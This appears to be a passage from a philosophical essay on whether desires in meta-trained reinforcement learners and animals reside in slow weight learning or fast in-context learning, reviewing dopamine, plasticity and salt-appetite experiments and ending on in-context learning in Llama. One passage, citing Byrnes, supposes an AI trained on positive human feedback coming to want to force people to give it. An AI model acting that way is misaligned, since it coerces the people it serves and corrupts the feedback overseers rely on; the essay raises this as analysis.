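The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed an answer in a 2014 paper. A blog post with the same title, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), explains it with a price tag. Saying that the price is more than you planned to spend is about the tag's content, while saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content. Shea argues that prediction errors, like the remark about the price, are about the content of a representation. A prediction error represents that the reward the agent expects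 from an action differs from the feedback, and by how much. It also has an imperative content, an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion to the difference.

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a network contains such a signal. The coin predictor's tally rule is equivalent to

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (tosses before this one + 3)

where the outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This looks exactly like learning from prediction errors with a learning rate that falls from a third to a quarter and so on. Yet a machine that adds one to a tally after each toss follows the rule perfectly without ever computing the difference between outcome and estimate. When a researcher fits a learning rate to a trained network's choices, then, a good fit doesn't show that the network contains an error signal.

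Recordings from inside the network are better evidence, but they can also mislead. If a network always predicts a reward of about 0.5, a unit that only registers wins will correlate almost perfectly with the prediction error. To tell a win signal from an error signal, researchers have to vary the prediction while holding the reward constant. A win worth 1 should produce an error of 0.5 when the network predicted 0.5, but only 0.1 when it predicted 0.9.

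Even a unit that passes this check might only be responding to surprising events in the world. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that statistical dependence alone can't distinguish a state that represents another representation from one that represents something external and is regularly caused by that other representation. If they are right, no correlation, however strong, would establish the content Shea describes.

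Shea's account suggests looking at what the signal does. If a unit carries a prediction error for the left lever, artificially raising its activity after a pull on the left should raise the network's later estimate of that lever, and raising it twice as much should have about twice the effect. Lowering its activity should lower the estimate. Such an experiment would give far better evidence on the learning test than a list of correlations.

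The switching bandit shows how a network could fail. Suppose the network has just been rewarded for pulling the right lever, so its estimate of the reward from the left lever is 0.9. It then pulls the left lever and is rewarded. The reward exceeds the estimate by 0.1, so a prediction error of the kind Shea describes would raise the estimate slightly. But the ideal estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Whatever produces this drop in a well-trained network, it isn't a prediction error for the left lever used in the normal way.

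In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor argues against Shea that prediction errors are evaluations rather than representations. On her view, a system can use evaluations to adjust itself, but they have a different function from representations. This dispute matters little for the learning test, which requires only that the signal drive learning.

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) treats errors as representations of the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. On the theory it uses, a signal gets its content from the functions of the parts that send and receive it, and reinforcement learning is one of the processes that can give a part its function. The outer loop could therefore have made some signal in the network a prediction error, and the signal would keep that content after the weights were frozen.

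The clearest candidate so far is Wang and Kurth-Nelson's variant that receives the prediction error as an input. A program outside the network computes the error, but the inner loop learns from it. To meet Shea's condition in full, the network would also have to revise its expectation of reward in proportion to the error, and a change in its choices does not show that it does so.

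## Experiments that block one loop in the brain

An engineer can stop a network's outer loop by setting the learning rate to zero. A brain has no such setting, but neuroscientists can interfere with slow and fast learning separately in small parts of it. Their experiments mostly concern what dopamine does, so the results bear on the argument from the brain, which assigns human desires to the outer loop on the grounds that dopamine underlies both the desires and the loop.

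### How to separate the loops in an animal

Synaptic plasticity, a lasting change in how strongly one neuron affects another, is the closest thing in an animal to a weight update. Much of it depends on an enzyme called CaMKII. Inhibiting CaMKII with a drug or a light-sensitive protein can keep neurons from strengthening their connections while they go on firing normally. This resembles freezing the weights, though only in the treated region.

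Researchers can also silence neurons for a few seconds, which stops the activity that would carry an inner loop but leaves the connections unchanged. They can instead make dopamine neurons fire, or stop firing, when a reward arrives. If rewards change an animal's choices through dopamine, a false dopamine signal should change them too.

If a brain region works like a meta-trained network, blocking its plasticity should slow an inexperienced animal's improvement over days of practice but leave an expert able to adapt normally when the rewards change. Silencing the region's activity should disrupt the expert's adaptation.

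### Practice and expertise in the orbitofrontal cortex

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori et al., 2023) tested these predictions in a part of the mouse's prefrontal cortex. The mice licked a spout on the left or the right for water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded one spout with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175), and these probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following the richer side. This slow improvement is the candidate for the outer loop, and the trial-by-trial shifts between sides are the candidate for the inner loop.

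The researchers gave five mice a protein that inhibits CaMKII under blue light, and switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 training sessions. Five littermates received a harmless fluorescent protein instead. Both groups chose the richer side about equally often in the first five days. After that, the mice with the inhibitor fell behind and were still behind in the last ten days. The block delayed their learning but didn't stop it.

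Five other mice with the same protein became experts before the researchers first switched on the light. Switching it on in every other session then made no detectable difference to their choices.

Hattori and colleagues silenced the region in six expert mice on about 13 percent of trials, using red light to activate inhibitory neurons there. On those trials, the mice largely stopped taking past rewards into account. They relied instead on a preference for one side that was unrelated to recent rewards and drifted slowly over days. Silencing 30 percent of the units in trained artificial networks had a similar effect.

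| Intervention | Improvement over days | Experts' choices within a session |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking plasticity | Slower | No detectable change |
| Silencing activity | Not tested | Past rewards have little influence |

The meta-learning account predicts this pattern. The researchers also checked in brain slices that the inhibitor prevented the growth that normally accompanies a strengthened connection, and that the light did not alter how the neurons fired. But other forms of plasticity don't need CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. These, or plasticity in the rest of the brain, could have helped the experts.

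Resetting an artificial network's hidden state erases what it has learned about the current bandit. In the mice, by contrast, reliance on past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one, although the light had been on for most of the time between two choices. Something outside the silenced tissue presumably kept a record. Hattori and colleagues think the region works with others that maintain and update values, so it probably does not contain the whole inner loop.

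The expert mice are a useful comparison for a network with frozen weights, because a mouse working for water clearly wants it. If desire required rewards to be changing connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, these mice would have lost their desire for water whenever the blue light was on and recovered it in the next session, with no change in behaviour, which is hard to believe. Schroeder is not committed to this, because the light did not reach the midbrain dopamine neurons or the striatum, where he thinks their signal has much of its effect. The experiment shows that a desire can survive when learning is blocked in one region, whereas an engineer who freezes a network blocks learning in all of it.

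### How values become fast and forgettable

Lee, Hennig and colleagues followed mice as they moved from slow to fast learning in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*. A mouse smelled one of two odours for 1.5 seconds, then received sweetened water or nothing. In the stable task, the same odour always preceded water. In the dynamic task, the odours swapped roles halfway through each 200-trial session, and each new session began with the pairing that ended the previous one.

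The researchers used licking during the odour, before any water could arrive, to measure how much reward the mouse expected. They estimated a time constant for each learning curve. For an exponential curve, this is the number of trials needed to complete about 63 percent of the change.

| Change in the odour's value | Inexperienced mice | Experts in the dynamic task |
|---|---|---|
| From no water to water | 80.5 trials | 2.4 trials |
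| From water to no water | 52.3 trials | 8.1 trials |

The first row overstates the effect of practice with reversals, because the figure of 80.5 trials comes from mice on their first day with the odours, whereas the experts had known both odours for weeks. The second row is fairer because it compares a first reversal with an expert's reversal, and it still shows a more than sixfold speed-up. The samples were small, with six inexperienced mice and five experts.

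To test whether the fast updates needed plasticity, Lee and colleagues injected a CaMKII inhibitor into the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning which cues predict good or bad outcomes. On the first day of the stable task, eight mice given the drug distinguished the odours less well than eleven mice given saline. The drug had no significant effect in seven mice that were already experts at the dynamic task.

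To test whether the amygdala was still involved in the task or plasticity elsewhere had taken over, the researchers silenced it with light in five trained mice. Silencing it during the odour made the mice lick more for the unrewarded odour in both tasks. Silencing it just before the odour impaired performance only in the dynamic task. This is good evidence that activity between trials carries information about which pairing currently holds. It does not show that the updating happens in the amygdala, since plasticity in another region could change the signals the amygdala receives. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the information about the current pairing comes from the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex.

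Fast learning had a cost. The researchers measured memory by comparing the licks on a mouse's first trial with each odour after a break with those at the end of the previous session:

index = (first licks, rewarded odour − first licks, unrewarded odour) / (same difference over the last five trials)

A mouse that ended a session with eight licks for the rewarded odour and one for the other, but began the next session with seven for each, would score 0. Four mice in the stable task still scored close to 1 after eight days without training, while seven mice in the dynamic task scored close to 0 after a single day. Even a five-minute pause within a session brought experts at the dynamic task down to chance.

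The mice began the new session by licking for both odours, so they still expected water and presumably still wanted it, but they had lost track of which odour predicted it. This suggests that an odour's value is not itself a desire. If it were, the experts' desires would have lasted less than five minutes. Pober's theory also implies that the desire for water can outlast any particular expectation about an odour, because a cue triggers a desire but isn't what the animal desires.

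Water arrived in this task whether or not the mouse licked beforehand, so licking is more useful for the expectation test than for the action test. A mouse could also lick out of habit. Lee and colleagues therefore measured dopamine release in the ventral striatum as a second indicator. After a five-minute pause, the dopamine response to the unrewarded odour had risen to about the level of the response to the rewarded one, but only in mice doing the dynamic task.

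Dopamine also reflected values that the mice had inferred. After a reversal, the researchers presented only one of the odours for up to 20 trials. When the other odour appeared, both the licking and the dopamine response of expert mice had already shifted towards its new value. Mice going through their first reversal did not make this inference. The inference also depended on training. When one odour lost its value, mice trained on odours with opposite values expected more from the other odour, while mice trained on odours whose values rose and fell together expected less.

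These results complicate the claim that dopamine belongs to the outer loop. The dopamine signal may change connections slowly, but its size depends on expectations that animals update within a few trials and forget within minutes. Similarly, in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model, the reward forecast used to compute the prediction error comes from the network's activity. So if desire depends on expected reward, as Pober holds, the dopamine system does not clearly place desire in either loop.

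Lee and colleagues also trained small recurrent networks, with 20 units each, whose weights changed at every time step. Setting the learning rate to zero prevented learning in the stable task, but trained networks could still handle reversals in the dynamic one. Whether the same outer-loop rule produced this inner loop depended on how many past time steps the training algorithm used to assign credit. Example networks with a window of 90 time steps never got faster at adapting to reversals, but those with a window of 360 did.

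### The two-step task

The experiments so far have blocked plasticity or activity but have not manipulated dopamine. To test whether dopamine carries the effect of a reward on the next choice, it helps to use a task in which reward does not simply favour repeating the last choice. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed such a task for people in 2011, and others have adapted it for rodents.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, used a version of the task in which a mouse first pokes its nose into a left or right port. In half the possible arrangements, poking left usually lights an upper port and poking right usually lights a lower one. These common transitions happen 80 percent of the time, and the other port lights up in the remaining 20 percent. The mouse then pokes the lit port and may get water. In most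 blocks of trials, either the upper or the lower port gives water with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2, and which one is better changes from time to time. In the other blocks, each gives water half the time.

Suppose the mouse goes left, the lower port lights up against the odds, and there is water. A simple learner that credits its first choice will go left again. A learner that knows the task will go right, because the water suggests that the lower port is now the good one. If we ignore the blocks with equal payoffs and assume the mouse started with no idea which port was better, the probability that the lower port is better rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of water there is now

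0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the chance at the upper port is 0.32. The two first choices therefore offer these chances of water:

Right: 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608

Left: 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.392

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained eight copies of their agent on a similar task, for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, and then froze the weights. After a reward that followed a rare transition, the agents tended to switch choices, as rats had in an earlier experiment by Miller and colleagues. One agent's prediction errors closely matched those of a program that plans ahead using a correct model of the task (r² = 0.89). A simpler learner's errors explained essentially nothing beyond what the planner's errors did.

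The agents' switching doesn't show that they plan. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues point out that an animal could produce the same pattern by tracking which port is currently better and following a fixed habit for each case, such as going left whenever the upper port is better.

In 18 mice and more than 180,000 trials, a reward after a common transition made the mice more likely to repeat their first choice, and a reward after a rare one made them more likely to switch. After unrewarded trials, the type of transition had little effect on their next first choice, although a missing reward is as informative as a reward in this task. As in the odour experiment, dopamine responses reflected inference. Water at one port increased the later response to that port and reduced the response to the other.

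### Changing dopamine without changing the choice

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then stimulated dopamine neurons. They made these neurons sensitive to light in seven mice and used five others as controls. On a quarter of the trials in a session, they delivered a short burst of light either just after the first choice or at the sound that indicated whether water would follow. If water affected the next choice through dopamine, stimulation at the sound should have acted like extra water, making the mice repeat their first choice after common transitions and switch after rare ones.

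Stimulation had no significant effect on the next choice. The researchers calculated that the data were about 21 times as probable if stimulation did nothing as if it acted like a reward (a Bayes factor of 0.048). Inhibiting the dopamine neurons at the outcome in seven other mice had no effect either (a Bayes factor of 0.062, or about 16 to one in favor of no effect).

The lack of effect was probably not due to weak stimulation, because the same burst just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice, and in a separate test they would poke a port to receive it. Inhibition also changed behavior in a simpler task, where it made mice less likely to repeat a choice. In the two-step task, stimulation at the outcome did make the mice start the next trial sooner.

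The researchers explain these results with a two-part model. A recurrent network representing the cortex learns to predict the next observation. A second network, representing the basal ganglia (which include the striatum), learns values and actions from reward prediction errors. Once trained, the model adapts to reward changes with all its weights fixed, because the recurrent activity tracks which port is better.

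In this model, a burst of dopamine changes the weights of the second network. A positive prediction error strengthens the action the agent just took in that situation. Just after the first choice, that action is going left or right. At the outcome, it is poking the lit port, and strengthening that doesn't help the agent choose between left and right on the next trial. The simulated stimulation therefore had the same effects on choice as stimulation had in the mice. So dopamine at the outcome could still have driven learning in the experiment by strengthening the poke, which the mice already performed reliably.

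The results challenge a theory that identifies desire with the dopamine system, but they don't refute it. Schroeder chose this system as the common cause of desire's familiar effects. Here the mice learned from reward where to go next, an apparent effect of wanting water, and this learning did not depend on the dopamine signal that the water produced. If the fast process counts as reward learning, dopamine is not the only reward-learning signal in the brain. Schroeder could reply that the water changed the mice's beliefs about the ports, and that these beliefs then guided how the mice acted on a desire for water they already had. The model fits this reply well, because its cortex learns to predict observations and its basal ganglia learn what to do about them.

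The drawback of this reply is that a defender of Schroeder would have to deny that fast adaptation to reward is the kind of learning that matters for desire. But I don't think the experiment itself settles the issue.

The researchers suppressed dopamine for one second at a time. Schroeder identifies a standing desire with a lasting organization, which would survive such a brief interruption.

### When dopamine does change the next choice

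In other experiments, dopamine at the outcome did influence later choices. In *Overriding phasic dopamine signals redirects action selection during risk/reward decision making*, Stopper, Tse and colleagues (2014) let rats choose between a lever that always gave a small amount of food and a risky lever that gave either a larger amount or nothing. They triggered dopamine release by stimulating the midbrain and suppressed it by stimulating the lateral habenula, which inhibits dopamine neurons.

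Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated this experiment with the variant of their agent in which one network predicts reward and a separate network receives the prediction error as an input and chooses the lever. In the simulation, the safe lever gave a reward of 1, and the risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.125. After training, the researchers kept the weights fixed and altered the prediction error.

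| Intervention in rats | Number of rats | Effect on later choices | Change to the simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress dopamine after a risky win | 11 | Fewer risky choices | Subtract 4 |
| Suppress dopamine after a safe reward | 8 | More risky choices | Subtract 1 |
| Trigger dopamine after a risky loss | 9 | More risky choices | Add 1 |

The simulated agent's choices shifted in the same directions. If the agent predicts a reward of 2 and wins 4, the error is 2, ignoring any change in expected later rewards. Subtracting 4 makes the error −2, the same as after a loss. The network that chooses the lever cannot distinguish the altered win from a loss, so it becomes less likely to take the risk.

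The standard interpretation is that false dopamine signals changed the connections behind the rats' lever presses. The simulation shows that the signals could instead have changed the rats' choices by giving the inner loop false information about reward. The rats' behaviour alone does not favour either explanation. A better test would be to alter dopamine while blocking plasticity in the regions it reaches. If the rats' choices still shifted, dopamine would probably be acting through neural activity.

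The two-step results give some reason to doubt that dopamine informs the inner loop. If it did, stimulation at the outcome should have changed what the mice inferred about the ports, and so their next choice. In Stopper and colleagues' task, the outcome directly follows the lever press, so ordinary reinforcement of the last action would explain the shift. Such reinforcement would also explain why Blanco-Pozo and colleagues could influence choices by stimulating just after the first poke. The comparison is not decisive, because the experiments used different species and methods. The mice could also hear and taste whether they had won, whereas Wang and Kurth-Nelson's lever-choosing network learned about rewards only from the error.

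If dopamine feeds the inner loop, the argument from the brain no longer favours the outer loop, because the system that Schroeder identifies with desire would serve both. If it doesn't, the argument still faces a difficulty, because the slow training of the cortex in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model doesn't use dopamine or reward. The brain would then have two slow processes, and dopamine would drive only the one that learns values and actions.

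Wang and Kurth-Nelson make a prediction that could help settle this. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, interfering with brief dopamine signals during early training should keep animals from developing the pattern of choices that looks like planning. Under the rival model, the cortex could still learn to track the better port, though the animal might have trouble learning how to use that information. The results from mice with blocked plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex don't favor either account, because the inhibitor would have impaired learning there whether dopamine or failed predictions drove it.

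### Could the models have failed?

Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024), in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, object to using meta-trained networks as models of the mind. Recurrent networks can approximate almost any function, and some have billions of parameters that don't correspond to recognizable mental processes, so they consider such models hard to interpret and falsify. They are responding to a proposal by Binz and colleagues about models of cognition, not to the animal experiments, but their concern also applies to comparisons between those animals and networks.

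The studies themselves show signs of this flexibility. The first version of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' network responded to missing rewards in a way that the mice did not. The researchers then changed its input so that the cortical network received only zeros on unrewarded steps, and the new version matched the mice. In the spout task, uncollected water stayed available, so returning to a side after neglecting it for a while was a good strategy. Hattori and colleagues' networks learned to do this and the mice did not, but the researchers did not count this difference against the networks because they had never intended them as accurate models of the brain.

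The objection is weaker against the experiments that block plasticity. If expert mice adapt through activity, they should keep following the richer side under blue light. That prediction did not depend on fitting a network's parameters to the mice, and its failure would have been a serious problem for the claim.

Vriens and colleagues prefer a model with fewer parameters, whose parts correspond to known brain regions. In this model, the medial prefrontal cortex monitors the rate of reward, which dopamine conveys. When the rate drops, the cortex triggers the release of more dopamine and norepinephrine, which improves performance but carries a penalty. The model also learns faster in volatile conditions, as people do, so this faster learning is not special evidence for an inner loop of the kind Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe. Because dopamine here affects current performance as well as learning,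 the model is closer to Schroeder's picture of the brain than to an artificial network whose training signal doesn't directly affect its next action. If the model is right, locating human desires in the dopamine system would give us little evidence about which loop carries desire in such a network.

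## Dividing desire between the loops

Thirsty mice still want water even when they no longer know which odour predicts it. Their desire outlasts their expectation, so perhaps neither loop carries desire alone. There are at least three ways to divide desire between the loops, and each applies an existing idea to a case it was not designed for.

On the storage view, the weights hold standing desires and the network's activity holds occurrent ones. This extends Pober's comparison of a standing desire to the wiring of a light bulb, with the weights as the wiring and the activity as the current.

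On the ends-and-means view, the outer loop fixes what the system wants for its own sake, and the inner loop forms instrumental desires, such as wanting the left lever because it now yields reward. On this view, the imagined networks with opposite training signals had opposite ends.

On the two-subject view, the whole system is one subject and the fast learner inside it is another, and their aims can differ. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, discuss a similar idea about animals from Barto and colleagues, who hold that reinforcement learning agents exist inside animal minds as homunculi and try to maximize whatever reward signals the rest of the mind gives them.

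### A thirsty mouse after a reversal

Suppose a thirsty mouse is choosing between two spouts, and the left one has been giving water on most trials. Then, without warning, the right spout starts giving water more often than the left. The mouse goes left a few more times, gets little water and switches. Slow changes in the connections between its neurons act as the outer loop, and the activity of those neurons acts as the inner loop.

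| Moment | Storage view | Ends-and-means view | Two-subject view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the left spout | Occurrent desire for water | Desire for water, and for the left spout as a means | Whole system wants water, fast learner wants the left spout |
| Grooming between trials | Standing desire for water | Both desires persist | Both aims persist |
| Still going left after the reversal | Occurrent desire for water | Same desire for water, outdated means | Two aims in conflict |

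The grooming mouse is a problem for the storage view. Its preference for the left spout is idle while it grooms, so the usual definition counts the preference as a standing desire, yet the mouse's neural activity holds it. A defender could reply that the preference is only information about where the water is. The storage view would then cover only the desire for water, and another view would have to explain what the inner loop adds.

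On the ends-and-means view, the mouse is mistaken after the reversal about how to get water, while on the two-subject view, two parties inside it disagree. The first description is better, because the mouse switches spouts once it has enough evidence. A conflict of aims would be more plausible if the fast learner kept pursuing the left spout after learning that it no longer gave water. If the fast learner just wants water, it has the same aim as the whole system, and the two-subject view counts one desire twice.

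### How many desires are there?

The storage view can avoid this kind of double counting. On Pober's account, a mouse that sees the spout has one standing desire for water, which the sight has switched on, rather than two desires. But then the storage view describes how a single desire depends on both loops, and no longer divides desires between them.

Wanting the left spout may be nothing more than wanting water and believing that the left spout provides it, which is a worry for the ends-and-means view. There is more reason to count two desires if an animal can lose one attraction and keep the other. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment by Balleine in which rats pressed a lever for food and then opened a flap to reach it. Rats that had learned this while hungry still pressed the lever often when tested on a full stomach, but they did not go through the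 flap. Rats that had learned it while full pressed slowly when tested hungry, but they went through the flap often.

The animal therefore remained drawn to the lever after it stopped wanting the food. This is evidence for two states, but the attraction to the lever no longer looks like an instrumental desire, which should end when the animal stops wanting the goal it serves. The attraction may have been a habit, or it may have come from value the lever acquired through earlier learning.

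Such cases show that the distinction between ends and means does not match the distinction between the loops. If a means works for long enough, slow learning can store it too, as it did in the mice doing the stable odour task. The bandit network's desire for the informative eleventh lever is an even clearer example because it is instrumental but comes from the outer loop. Defenders of the ends-and-means view should therefore say that the inner loop forms instrumental desires and the outer loop can form both instrumental desires and desires for ends.

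With this correction, the view sensibly implies that a network with frozen weights keeps the ends it already has and goes on forming new means to them. The storage view also implies that standing desires survive, because the weights do. On the two-subject view, removing the outer loop removes part of one subject, and perhaps all of it, although the network's next action stays the same.

### A planner whose desires keep changing

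If the outer loop keeps running, the learner's goals may change. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, contrasts two ways of producing a capable learner. In one, a training process scores and adjusts a network, perhaps over millions of episodes, and may produce a mesa-optimizer. In the other, programmers write an algorithm that learns about the world and makes plans, and a second process sends it rewards as it runs. This "steered" learner might need only one very long episode.

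People experience steering when they try a new food, find it delicious and form the goal of eating it again. Byrnes thinks the human brain involves both search and steering, since evolution searched for its design and older parts of the brain steer the neocortex during life.

Once Wang and colleagues froze their networks' weights, the outer loop no longer changed them. Even during training on the two-armed bandits, the outer loop never gave a network a new goal in the middle of an episode.

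*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a steered learner as a planner and a "demon" that edits the planner's desires. The planner begins with no desires. If its desire for an outcome is set at 10 points and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire to narrow the gap. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the planner was thinking about. Once a desire predicts its reward accurately, the editing stops. This is why a child who has learned to want sweets need not start wanting the brain signals that accompany them after learning some neuroscience.

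Byrnes describes the whole system as maximizing reward and the planner as the part with desires. This description fits a single subject, the planner, whose desires another process keeps changing. That process needs no desires of its own, because it only compares two numbers and adjusts one of them.

Resistance is better evidence for the two-subject view. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who never smokes for fear of becoming addicted, whose present desires thus prevent reward learning from creating a new one. People do not resist every such change. Byrnes would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he stopped loving his children. But only the planner in these examples foresees or plans anything, so they don't show that the reward process wants something. A bandit network has even less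 scope for conflict, because nothing in its inputs indicates that training could change its aims.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* also distinguishes between learning that changes beliefs and learning that changes desires. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes only a belief, while discovering that an activity is pleasant creates a desire. If an engineer stops only the learning that changes desires, the system keeps its current desires and continues learning how to satisfy them. If both kinds continue, its desires increasingly match the reward function, including the function's mistakes. A system that gets reward for positive human feedback might come to want to force people to give that feedback.

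This agrees with the ends-and-means view about what happens when updates stop or continue. But Byrnes assumes a design that stores beliefs and desires separately. In Wang and colleagues' networks, training changes one set of weights that contributes to both, so an engineer has no obvious way to freeze only the ends.

### Wanting salt for the first time

Both halves of Byrnes's picture rely on learning, but an animal's desires can also change because its body changes. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) demonstrated this with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever predicted sugar water, which they liked, and a third predicted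 nothing.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the brain signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. Until then, they had only ever found such strong salt disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

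Slow learning had taught the rats that the lever meant salt, but apparently no learning in either loop had taught them that salt was good. A learner that stored only a single value for the lever, based on past outcomes, would have kept avoiding it. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified form is

attraction = r + log κ + γV(next)

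Here r is the value the animal has learned, κ represents its present bodily state, and the last term covers later rewards. Suppose r is −2 and there are no later rewards. In the normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the attraction is −2. If a salt shortage raises κ to 55, the logarithm is about 4 and the attraction becomes +2, with no change in r. To fit the experiment, κ must rise for the salt lever only, and the formula does not explain how the brain does this.

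The change also affects the dopamine system. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats in a normal state tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced higher peaks than sugar did. So on the learning test, the rats could desire salt as soon as they needed it, because obtaining it would then have contributed to a positive signal.

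The storage view can explain this well. The rats may always have had wiring that makes them want salt when they lack it, and the injections activated it for the first time. But evolution, rather than reward learning during the rats' lives, presumably built that wiring. This is awkward for the claim that the outer loop fixes an animal's ends. Schroeder could say that the rats had always wanted their sodium at its set point and that salt was only a means. In that case they acquired an instrumental desire without learning that salt restores sodium, so the inner loop doesn't seem to have formed it either. And gnawing a metal lever is not a means to salt, since in training the salt arrived whatever the rat did.

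*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that the rats might instead have generalized from experience, if they had at times been slightly short of salt and tasted a little in their feed. Byrnes considers this less likely than an innate circuit that responds to the prospect of salt, but thinks it worth checking.

Bodily need does not always change behaviour so quickly. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine that Byrnes compares with this one, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Byrnes suspects timing explains the difference, because the salt had arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the sugar water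 required a press, a walk and the opening of a flap. If so, need can immediately change the appeal of something imminent, but an animal may have to learn before it values an action whose reward comes later.

The bandit networks have no bodily needs, so nothing comparable can happen to them. But engineers can give an agent something similar to a need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a reinforcement learning agent with a drive function that measures how far its internal state is from a set point.

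### Three loops

If evolution supplies some of an animal's ends, a division between two loops leaves one out. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with all three. An evolutionary algorithm set the innate weights of networks with 70 neurons, along with a plasticity value for each connection that determined how much it could change during life. Each network then lived through 400 trials of one task, and a reward signal changed its connections after each trial. Within a trial, the network's activity had to retain information about two successive signals so that it could give the right response. The strength of each connection was

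weight = innate weight + plasticity × learned change

After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn to report whether the two signals matched, a task they had not evolved on. When Miconi repeated the experiment without plasticity, the networks learned neither this task nor the ones they had evolved on.

Miconi's middle loop, like dopamine learning in an animal, corresponds to the outer loop in ordinary meta-learning. A theory that assigns intrinsic desires to "the outer loop" must therefore specify whether it means lifelong learning or evolution. The storage view is similarly ambiguous, because each weight combines what evolution set with what the network learned. The fastest loop is also a weak candidate for desire here, because it holds the signals in memory within a trial, and the reward arrives only after the response.

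In other systems, a slow process shapes what drives a fast learner. Sandbrink and colleagues' fast learner is a table of estimated payoffs for ten levers, which starts each life of 100 pulls at zero. A recurrent network, trained by reward over 500,000 lives, adds preferences of its own. In most of the experiments this network sees the agent's past choices but not its rewards. The two parts have equal influence:

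choice probabilities = 0.5 × table's + 0.5 × network's

Sandbrink and colleagues call the network's contribution "intrinsic motivation", meaning motivation that doesn't depend on rewards the agent has received. This differs from an intrinsic desire. In one experiment, pulling the first lever gave a reward of about 10 in every life, and pulling any of the others gave about 0 on average. The network favoured the first lever from the first pull, and the agent's total reward was 999.9 per life, compared with 532.7 for a learner that chose at random half the time.

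Suppose the first lever then stopped giving rewards. The table would soon favour another lever, but the network, which cannot detect rewards, would still favour the first. The agent would therefore still pull the first lever about half the time. The case for the two-subject view is stronger here than it was with the mouse, because the two parts would favour different levers for the rest of the agent's life. But one could also describe a single agent with an urge that it cannot unlearn. The urge passes the action test, but it resembles Radioman's urge to turn on radios, since nothing about reaching the first lever would still act as a reward.

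A slow process can instead adjust the fast learner's reward, as the search in Singh and colleagues' simulations did when it made opening boxes rewarding. Sandbrink and colleagues point out that motivation acts before a choice and can stop an agent from trying something dangerous, whereas this kind of reward usually arrives afterwards and changes what the agent learns. By the learning test, adjusting the reward gives the fast learner a new end, for which it then has to find the means. That end stays fixed if the slow process stops, but if the process keeps running between lives, later agents may start with different ends, even with the same learning rule and the same boxes.

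## Checking whether language models learn from reward in context

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Training changes the weights to make the actual next word more probable, so it uses correct answers instead of rewards. If the resulting model can still improve from rewards listed in its prompt, its inner loop learns from reward although its outer loop does not. On a learning-based theory of desire, only the inner loop could then carry a desire for those rewards. Many models are later trained with rewards, so it matters whether an experimenter used a model from before or after that stage.

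### How a prompt can replace the hidden state

Where a recurrent network keeps its record of a task in the hidden state, a language model can find one in its context, the text it receives as input. Before attempt t, the context contains

C(t) = attempt 1, reward 1, …, attempt t−1, reward t−1

and the model produces its next attempt from the task description and C(t), with its weights θ frozen. Starting a new conversation erases the record, much as resetting the hidden state does in a recurrent network.

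Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when a model's attempts improve as its context fills with earlier attempts and their rewards. But the model might improve because it copies parts of earlier attempts regardless of their rewards, or just because it gets more tries.

### Prediction errors in Llama

The early evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-weight model trained only to predict the next word. In each episode of the first task, a simple text game, the model picks left or right and sees an apple or an orange, but earns no points. It then picks left or right again and gets some points. The prompt asks for as many points as possible and lists the earlier episodes.

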